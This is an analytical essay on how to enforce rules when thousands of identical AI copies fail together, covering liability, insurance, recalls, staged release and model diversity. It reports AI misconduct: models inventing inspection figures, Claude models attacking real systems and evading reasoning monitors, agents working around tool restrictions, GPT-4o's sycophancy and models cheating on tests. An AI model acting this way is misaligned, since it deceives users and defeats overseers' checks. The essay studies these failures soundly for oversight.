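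The historian Yuval Noah Harari has objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. One reply is that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable keys would make them easier to control.

They come closest to the problem of copies in replying to the worry that A-corps could gradually take over the economy. They say voters could, among other measures, require developers to vary their training "to prevent a monoculture of AI goals". That would address the common cause directly, but a government could require it without creating A-corps.

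### Building obedience in beforehand

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing violations through design. The law would impose duties on AI agents themselves, about as broad as those it imposes on people, and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey them. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order from its user. The paper's main concern is government, where agents willing to follow unlawful orders could make tyranny easier. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal extends the traditional law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employer wants.

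Earlier scholars often imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They expect future agents to look up the relevant law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

Copies have the great advantage that training one model to obey changes them all. If the share of copies that break the rule under the trigger condition fell from 10% to 0.1%, there would be about 10 violations on a bad day instead of 1,000. At least 99.5% of the copies would have to obey to keep violations within the office's capacity of 50.

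But copies of a model disposed to follow the law also share its mistakes. If the model misreads a rule about safety records, all 10,000 copies may misread it the same way and break the rule while trying to follow it. The result could be worse than if 10% of them had invented a figure that day.

Even if AI systems obeyed existing law perfectly, some harm might remain. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, if 10,000 copies of a model phone a clinic on the same morning to ask about appointments, patients cannot get through, even though each call is lawful and harmless on its own.

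In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and her co-authors also tested a simple version of built-in obedience by adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user requested. Across nine kinds of pressure from employees, the instruction raised compliance by an average of 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM.

Compliance was hardest to maintain under an urgent deadline. Without the instruction, it fell to 9% or lower in every model when the regulation had neutral wording and a small fine. With the instruction, compliance recovered to 100% in Qwen 3.5 Flash but stayed at zero in DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma. A deadline can easily be a common cause of violations, since every copy in an accounts department faces the end of the financial year at the same time.

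O'Keefe and his co-authors want obeying the law to be one of an agent's basic drives, not just a sentence in its prompt, so these failures do not refute their proposal. But the failures do suggest that developers should test whether agents still obey the law under the pressures that whole fleets will face.

Supporters of A-corps need not oppose this approach. Arbel and Salib co-wrote O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, which describes law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology. The original proposal was also meant to complement the liability of users, deploying companies and developers, especially where liability alone is a weak safeguard, as in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

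### Sanctioning the deploying company

The lift-inspection firm did not train the model, but it chose software that rejected blank fields. A fine would give the firm a reason to accept honest blanks, which would remove the trigger condition without changing the weights. Other firms that read about the fine could do the same. Companies are better targets for deterrence than copies because they remember sanctions and can act on them next time.

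A deploying company can also switch models. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, across all the combinations of wording and penalty that Okamoto and her co-authors tried without other pressures. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of how they trained their models predicted how often a model would comply, so a company that feared a fine would need to run its own tests. If enough customers chose models for their compliance, developers would have a commercial reason to improve it.

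One case may be enough if a single company deployed all 10,000 copies. If 2,000 small firms had deployed five each, about 820 of them would have at least one violation on the same bad day, and the office would again have hundreds of cases. Many of these firms might have had no realistic way to discover the disposition. They would learn little from a fine they could not have avoided, except to use less AI.

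### Making the developer pay

A developer can change the weights that all the copies share. Suing the developer could replace thousands of cases against users with one, and the cost would fall on the company best able to remove the model's tendency to break the rule.

The comparison with Walmart is less favourable to developers than it first appears, because a developer can test a model repeatedly before release. This gives the developer a better chance of finding a harmful disposition than an employer has of identifying a dangerous employee, though it can still miss a trigger condition it did not think to test.

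Liability works less well when many losses happen at once. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model causes an average of 100 losses a year, each of $1 million. If the losses are independent, they will total between about $80 million and $120 million in most years, which the developer may be able to pay from its income. The same average could come from an event that happens once in 50 years and causes 5,000 losses at once. Those losses would total $5 billion, so the developer would go bankrupt and victims would recover at most 40% of what they lost.

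This also weakens deterrence. The event causes an average of $100 million of harm a year, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $40 million a year. If it considered only its finances, it would spend no more than that on prevention. Higher damages would not close the gap, because the developer could not pay them. A-corps would have the same problem, since their inventors favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested.

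### Why insurers fear simultaneous losses

A government could require the developer to insure the missing $3 billion. But insurers depend on most of their customers not claiming at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one of those models could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once, which insurers call *accumulation risk*.

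As of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have started to withdraw that cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings.

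A few insurers do offer AI-specific policies, with limits of up to $50 million, or 1% of the $5 billion event. Trout and his co-authors describe excluding failures of the underlying model as the most workable approach at present. A policy with that exclusion could cover a company's own mistakes but not a disposition that came with the model, which is the cause most likely to affect thousands of policyholders at once.

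The exclusion could be hard to apply. After the lift inspections, the insurer might blame the model while the firm blamed its own form. Trout and his co-authors suggest running the same prompts through the model without the customer's software. If the model still invented figures, the fault would more likely lie with the model. The insurer could run this test only if the customer had kept suitable records.

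Insurers and customers may also disagree about whether 1,000 similar losses count as one event. Suppose each loss is $80,000, and the policy pays up to $50 million per event after the customer has paid the first $100,000. If the losses count as 1,000 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is below $100,000. If they count as one event, it pays the full $50 million. With losses of $1 million each and no overall limit, the insurer would instead benefit from counting them as one event, because it would pay $50 million rather than $900 million. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and his co-authors recommend stating in advance whether errors from the same source count as a single loss.

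The paper has stronger evidence about how insurers are behaving than about how large the losses will be. It describes several ways many AI systems could fail together, but acknowledges that such failures have not yet caused catastrophic losses. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

Some arrangements already reduce the risk. Developers offer several families of models, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. The backup is useful when a model stops working, because the failure is obvious. But a false inspection report looks much like a true one, so a company may not realise it needs the backup until the reports have gone out.

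Trout and his co-authors propose that developers pool money in a mutual insurer they own together, to cover losses too large for ordinary insurance. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, and governments could cover the largest losses. Private insurers could cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars with some strain, but the authors doubt these insurers could cover much more.

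Insurance can also encourage prevention before anyone has broken a rule. Trout and his co-authors want insurers to base premiums partly on tests of the system. Lower premiums for models that leave a field blank when the database fails would give companies a reason to choose those models and developers a reason to train them.

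## Learn from one violation and correct every copy

The strongest reply to the pessimistic argument is that identical weights also help enforcement. One copy's violation is evidence about all the others, and a developer that replaces the weights changes every copy it runs. Police in a town with 1,000 burglars have to make 1,000 arrests, but a developer with 10,000 copies that share one bad disposition may need only one good investigation and one new set of weights.

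How many violations a correction prevents depends on how quickly the trigger condition reaches the copies. Suppose it reaches 100 of the 10,000 copies each day, and 10% of those break the rule. If the company corrects the model after five days, about 50 violations will have happened, and the correction will prevent the other 950. But if the condition reaches all the copies on one morning, about 1,000 violations will happen before anyone has read the first report, and the correction can only prevent violations the next time the condition occurs.

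### What one violation reveals

An official thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a disposition to invent figures when the database is down. With the disposition, a copy would invent a figure in 10% of such cases. Without it, a copy would still do so in 0.01% of cases, through some unrelated slip. The official watches one copy meet the condition and sees it invent a figure. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the model has the disposition is now

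(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The violation was unlikely in either case, but 1,000 times as likely with the disposition as without it. Since the copies share their weights, the 91% applies to the whole fleet. If the condition reached all 10,000 copies, the official should now expect about 910 violations, up from 11.

If 1% of a firm's human inspectors had this habit, seeing one of them invent a figure would raise the chance that this inspector had the habit to 91%. The chance for each of the others would stay at about 1%, unless they had picked up their habits from the same source.

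The official also has to know how many copies met the condition. If all 10,000 did and only one invented a figure, the official can practically rule out the 10% disposition, because it would have produced about 1,000 violations. The background rate also matters, because if copies without the disposition invented figures 1% of the time, one violation would raise the official's estimate only to about 9%.

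### Why clean tests say so little

Tests that find no violation are informative if they recreate the condition that would trigger it. If the model invents no figures in 20 runs with the database down, the chance that it is disposed to invent them in that situation falls from 1% to about 0.12%.

Clean tests under other conditions leave the probability of the disposition at 1%. When the database is working, a copy with the disposition behaves exactly like a copy without it, so we couldn't tell them apart even after a million honest reports. If there are 100 untested conditions, each with an independent 1% chance of triggering some disposition, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

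Anthropic found such a gap in its own testing. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

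### From the first violation to restored service

After a violation, those responsible should confirm that other copies behave the same way, restrict the affected use, correct the model or roll it back, retest it, and then restore the use. Different people control different steps, and each step can fail in a different way.

The deploying company can often test this suspicion by recreating the situation and running the model again, say 50 times. A model with the 10% disposition has a 99.5% chance of breaking the rule at least once in those runs, compared with 0.5% for a model without it. If all 50 runs are clean, the probability that the model has the disposition falls from 91% to about 5%.

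A few reruns can miss a violation, however. The UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of those runs. Someone who checked only three runs, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of seeing none of these actions.

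A copy that behaved well once may also have been lucky. In one of the four earlier incidents, a research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in that run, and in most of the new runs the model continued the attack.

Investigators should also search old records, because they now know what to look for. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group containing the fourth incident, by then seven months old. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. Such automated reviews can miss incidents. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's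 reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

The deploying company also decides whether to restrict the affected use. The lift-inspection firm could send every report with a missing figure to a person and leave the rest to the copies. This works only if the firm has identified the trigger condition correctly. If any missing figure triggers the violation but the firm restricts only reports with missing brake figures, the copies will go on inventing cable measurements. Suspending all the copies avoids that mistake but also stops the work they do correctly. Where the harm is irreversible, it makes sense to restrict first and confirm afterwards, since a false alarm wastes only the time needed for the reruns.

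The developer then chooses how to correct the model. Adding a sentence to the standing prompt takes minutes, though the effect may last only while the sentence is there. Rolling back to an earlier version is also fast, but it brings back that version's faults and doesn't help if that version had the same disposition. Retraining can change the disposition itself, but it takes longer and can introduce a new disposition into every copy.

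People who did not make the correction should retest the model. To be 95% confident that the violation rate is below the 0.5% the office can handle, they need about 600 runs without a violation. If they test only situations the developer trained on, the model may pass because it has learned those situations.

Finally, the deploying company restores the use, preferably with the agreement of the office that found the violation. The company loses money every day it waits, so it may be tempted to restore the use too early. It can reduce the risk by restoring it to a small share of the copies first. Suppose the retest leaves a 10% chance that the disposition has survived. If the first copy to meet the condition breaks the rule, that chance rises to 99%, and the company should restrict the use again.

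### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, can update the driving software in its whole fleet. In August 2025 it produced a new release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the way and drove past the bus while the red lights were still flashing.

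Waymo described this fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report covers 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. By contrast, a recall over a badly tightened bolt might include thousands of cars whose bolts were fine.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 over a single incident, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged that there had very probably been others. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

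The first violation that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Every affected car had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first violation. The formal recall followed on 10 December and required no further updates to the cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

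Violations continued after the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 violations in Austin by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, began its own inquiry into the Austin incidents.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall remedy was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period before it was much shorter. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by about three quarters.

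Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not published its total count, so outsiders cannot make this calculation with real figures. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But citations miss many cases. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin's schools alone had counted 19 violations by late November 2025. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents after the fix. The cars may still have the original fault, or they may be passing buses for a different reason.

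The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school, but Waymo does not seem to have done so. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company by email whether it had complied or planned to. When Waymo announced the recall in December, Good Morning America reported that the cars would keep running. The district repeated its request in January.

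### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update within days because the copies ran on machines it controlled and it had an earlier version ready. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage this behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

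OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up, and users often like agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the adjustments together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. User approval was a poor way to detect this fault because sycophantic answers please users.

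The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a rollback the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company went slowly to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems like this one as grounds for stopping a release.

### Anthropic's false police tip

A developer can have a complete record of a violation and still not notice it for months. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out an example task for each of a set of randomly chosen web pages. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

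Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on 7 October. Their website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had acted on it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

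Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action. Claude models had also run commands on a server through a software flaw, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

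In most of these cases, the model could not finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. That restriction is much wider than a ban on submitting forms. Its drawback is that tests without the live internet may not bring out behaviour that depends on it.

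| Case | Reach | Behaviour began | Decision or discovery | Correction or restriction in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,067 cars | 22 September 2025 (first known case) | 30 October | 17 November; violations continued |
| GPT-4o | A service with 500 million weekly users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | About 29 April |
| Claude's false tip | One known tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | By 9 October; training changes under way |

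In all three cases, the decision or discovery took longer than the response that followed. Faster recognition would have helped more than faster updates, especially at Anthropic, where no one read the record for ten weeks.

### Who can order a withdrawal

All three companies acted on their own systems. If a company refuses, an official needs a legal power to make it act, ideally one that covers the whole model.

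US vehicle law already works this way. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and provide a remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if it doesn't. One recall covers every car with the defective software. NHTSA can reopen the matter if the remedy seems inadequate, as it did with Waymo. But these powers cover only vehicles and their equipment, so they would not apply to a language model that writes lift reports.

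The European Union has a comparable power over general-purpose AI models. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. Before making a request, it may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding.

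The European Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But it says its first choice will be informal talks about compliance, which were already under way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available.

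This procedure is better suited to a dangerous model than to many violations in one morning. Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue, and a model's tendency to invent brake figures at one firm would probably not count as a systemic risk across the EU. An enforcement office facing 1,000 violations would still have to rely first on the deploying company to restrict the model's use.

### What withdrawal does to users

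Without a recall law, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as part of what has become, in practice, a licensing system.

Users were without the models for 19 days. Such a withdrawal affects everyone who relies on a model, including customers whose use has caused no trouble. If an authority withdrew the lift-inspection model, the firm would have to find human inspectors for 2,000 lifts or leave some out of service.

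A firm with a backup model from another developer could switch within hours. The backup would probably not share the old model's disposition, but it would have others, which the firm might never have tested under its own conditions. If many firms switched to the same backup, they would soon all depend on one model again.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much of a year earlier. Withdrawing a model does more harm when more people rely on it, so officials may be more reluctant to order a withdrawal, and a developer that knows this has less reason to fear one. Officials can more credibly threaten to restrict a single use, as long as they can identify which use triggers the violations.

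### Copies that a correction cannot reach

A developer can replace the weights only on machines it controls. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download can later publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute made this point after the GPT-4o rollback, which would have been impossible if users had been running their own copies.

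Suppose 2,000 firms each run five copies of a downloaded model, and 90% of the firms install the corrected version. The other 200 firms still have 1,000 uncorrected copies. If all of those copies meet the trigger condition and 10% break the rule, there will be about 100 violations, twice what the office in the staffing example can handle in a day. To reduce that number, officials would have to find the 200 firms. A recall order to the developer could stop new downloads from its own website, but files on other people's machines would still work.

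### Corrections that hold only narrowly

A correction that reaches every copy may still change less than the developer intended, because retraining on one kind of violation can teach a model to avoid that kind and little else. The lift-inspection copies might learn to leave the brake field blank but keep inventing cable measurements.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of older Claude models at Anthropic. When they trained a model on cases that closely resembled a test of misbehaviour, it did better on that test but not in separate audits. When they instead trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems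 that behave well.

These results suggest that developers can make a correction apply more broadly by teaching a model the reasons for a rule, but the problem is not solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

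Some corrections work only partly. Anthropic built a simulated version of the kind of exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The company thinks changes in training probably explain some of the improvement, but it found no single root cause. It is also cautious about the 30% figure, because the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

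If those rates held and all 10,000 copies faced such a situation on the same day, the newer models would cut the office's backlog from 160 days to 60.

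## Limit how many copies can fail together

Correcting the model after the first violation comes too late to prevent others that same morning. If an enforcement office can handle 50 cases a day, the company has to deploy its models so that one trigger condition seldom causes many more than 50 violations. It can expose fewer copies to the condition at a time, or divide the work among models that break the rule under different conditions.

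### Start with a few copies

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new model to a small share of its users or tasks, and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the company in the staffing example installs a new model in 100 of its 10,000 copies and keeps an older, well-behaved model in the others. If the trigger condition reaches every copy and 10% of those running the new model break the rule, there are about 10 violations instead of 1,000. The office can deal with them the same day, and the developer can correct the model before the other 9,900 copies receive it.

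A hundred copies are enough to reveal a disposition this strong, because the chance that none of them breaks the rule on a bad day is about 1 in 38,000. Weaker dispositions can go unnoticed. If 1% of copies break the rule when the condition arises, there is a 37% chance that the trial will show no violations, even though a full release would produce about 100.

The length of the trial is a bigger problem, because the condition arises on one day in 100 and a 30-day trial has only a 26% chance of including such a day. In most cases the model would pass, the company would release it everywhere, and the next time the condition arose there would be 1,000 violations. A 300-day trial would almost certainly include the condition, but the developer may well have replaced the model by then, and every update restarts the trial.

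The company can save time by creating a condition that somebody has already thought of, for example by disconnecting the 100 copies from the database on a quiet afternoon. It also helps to choose the 100 copies at random. If they all write about new hotels with complete service histories, they will rarely have to deal with a missing figure.

Some conditions appear only after full release. In Anthropic's bandwidth experiment, agents flooded a system because too many of them needed it at once. A hundred copies might have enough bandwidth, and the shortage would begin only when the other 9,900 start work.

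Even after full release, the company can limit how many copies one condition affects. If it divides the fleet among 20 databases, each database failure affects 500 copies and causes about 50 violations. If each database fails on one day in 100, at least one will fail on about 18% of days, and the average will still be 10 violations a day. But if all 20 databases are in one building, a power outage may shut them all down at once.

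### Divide the work among different models

Suppose the company replaces its single model with ten, each running in 1,000 copies. Each model has its own trigger condition, which arises independently on one day in 100. When it does, 10% of that model's copies break the rule. The chance that at least one model fails on a given day rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. But a typical failure produces about 100 cases instead of 1,000, so the office can clear them in two days instead of 20. Two or more models fail on the same day about once in 230 days.

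Independence is a strong assumption for models that work in the same place. When a shared database goes down, all ten models lose it, so independence would require nine of them to respond honestly to the same condition that makes one invent figures. Suppose instead that 40% of each model's bad days come from conditions that affect all ten models, which makes the correlation between any two models' bad days about 0.4.

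| Fleet of 10,000 copies | Days with some failure | Typical failure | Days with about 1,000 violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Ten independent models | 9.6% | 100 | Practically none | 32 |
| Ten models, correlation 0.4 | 6.2% | 100 | 1 in 250 | 67 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the worst days become less frequent but are as bad as before. The effective number of independent models among the ten is about 2.2.

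### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Long before language models, software engineers had a similar idea called *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The majority is very reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random test cases. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A few difficult geometric calculations caused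 most of the shared failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different coding tools helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

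Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested such voting with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all five. A company could use majority voting for inspection reports by having three models write each one, at about three times the cost.

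### How alike are models from different developers?

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

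In the same study, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with different models. Four small open models answered questions that each had one true and one false answer. Across the questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.679, while those of two different models had a correlation of 0.396. Ten agents would therefore count as about 1.4 independent agents if they were copies of one model, and about 2.2 if they were all different models. When copies of one model traded on the answers in a simulated market, increasing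 their number from 5 to 40 made no clear difference to accuracy.

Part of the similarity came from preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model to give answers that human or automated judges rate highly. In one model family, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. When Begin and colleagues instructed ten copies of one model to take different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. A company may therefore gain some variety without changing models. However, the questions were about popular misconceptions, which many models may have learned from the same web pages, so correlations could be lower on other subjects.

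A company can't tell how varied its models are from a list of their suppliers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven models each traded in 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the rest was for each of the 21 pairs of models. Having the same provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 or 0.28, depending on the measure of capability), but more capable pairs were significantly more alike. With only 21 pairs, the test could have missed a modest provider effect. Kim and colleagues compared many more pairs and found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies.

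Different models can also fail together when they all read the same information. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which every trader saw comments claiming the asset was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. The comments misled all three models they tested, each in a separate market. When AI agents did all the trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. A market with a mixture of the three models would probably have mispriced the asset too.

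Correlations between pairs of models can make a mixed fleet look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 language models from 21 providers. A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of questions, but they were all wrong on 5.2%. Counting joint failures directly is therefore better here too.

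Companies can also look for models that differ in measurable ways. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts. Two texts take up less space when compressed together if they contain similar patterns, so the saving indicates how alike two models' writing is. The researchers then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. Beyond what chance would produce, wrong answers coincided about half as much in the most different pairs as in the most similar ones. The overall relationship was modest, so the method could help a company shortlist models but couldn't replace tests under the trigger conditions the company is worried about.

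### From shared errors to shared rule-breaking

Most of these studies measure shared errors, not shared rule-breaking. A wrong answer to a test question usually reflects a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas a model that invents a brake figure may be able to identify it as invented. The correlations would carry over only if whatever makes models err alike also made them break rules alike, and if the conditions that trigger violations reached different models on the same days. Two developers could train on the same web pages and still differ greatly in how strictly they penalise invented figures.

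Models may share dispositions because developers use similar methods to train them to behave. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven such methods and tentatively concluded that they might fail in many of the same conditions. They illustrate the danger with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together.

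Ozer and Nti (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave models programming tasks like Vaid's, with one test that contradicted the written specification. For example, a program had to ignore punctuation when recognising palindromes, but one test required it to reject a palindrome that contained punctuation. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Two more models, added later, cheated in 69% and 100%.

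So models from several developers broke the rule under the same condition. If a company divided 10,000 copies equally among these seven models and every copy faced such a task on the same day, about 5,600 would cheat. None would if all the copies ran on either Claude model, so choosing a good model would help far more than mixing models. But a company can't always tell in advance which model to choose. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked about hypothetical dilemmas. Mixing models at least keeps the company from running every copy on the worst one.

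Removing the trigger condition worked even better. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 91 runs in which AI agents had ten hours to improve a small language model. An automated judge flagged cheating in 10 of 14 runs on one task and in none of 15 on another. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly cheated by writing training data based on the test questions, while the GPT models tended to repeat the same training and keep the luckiest result. The paper concludes that whether agents cheat depends on the task, and how they cheat depends on the model. If this holds for a fleet of different models, investigators could face many violations on the same day and have to look for several kinds at once.

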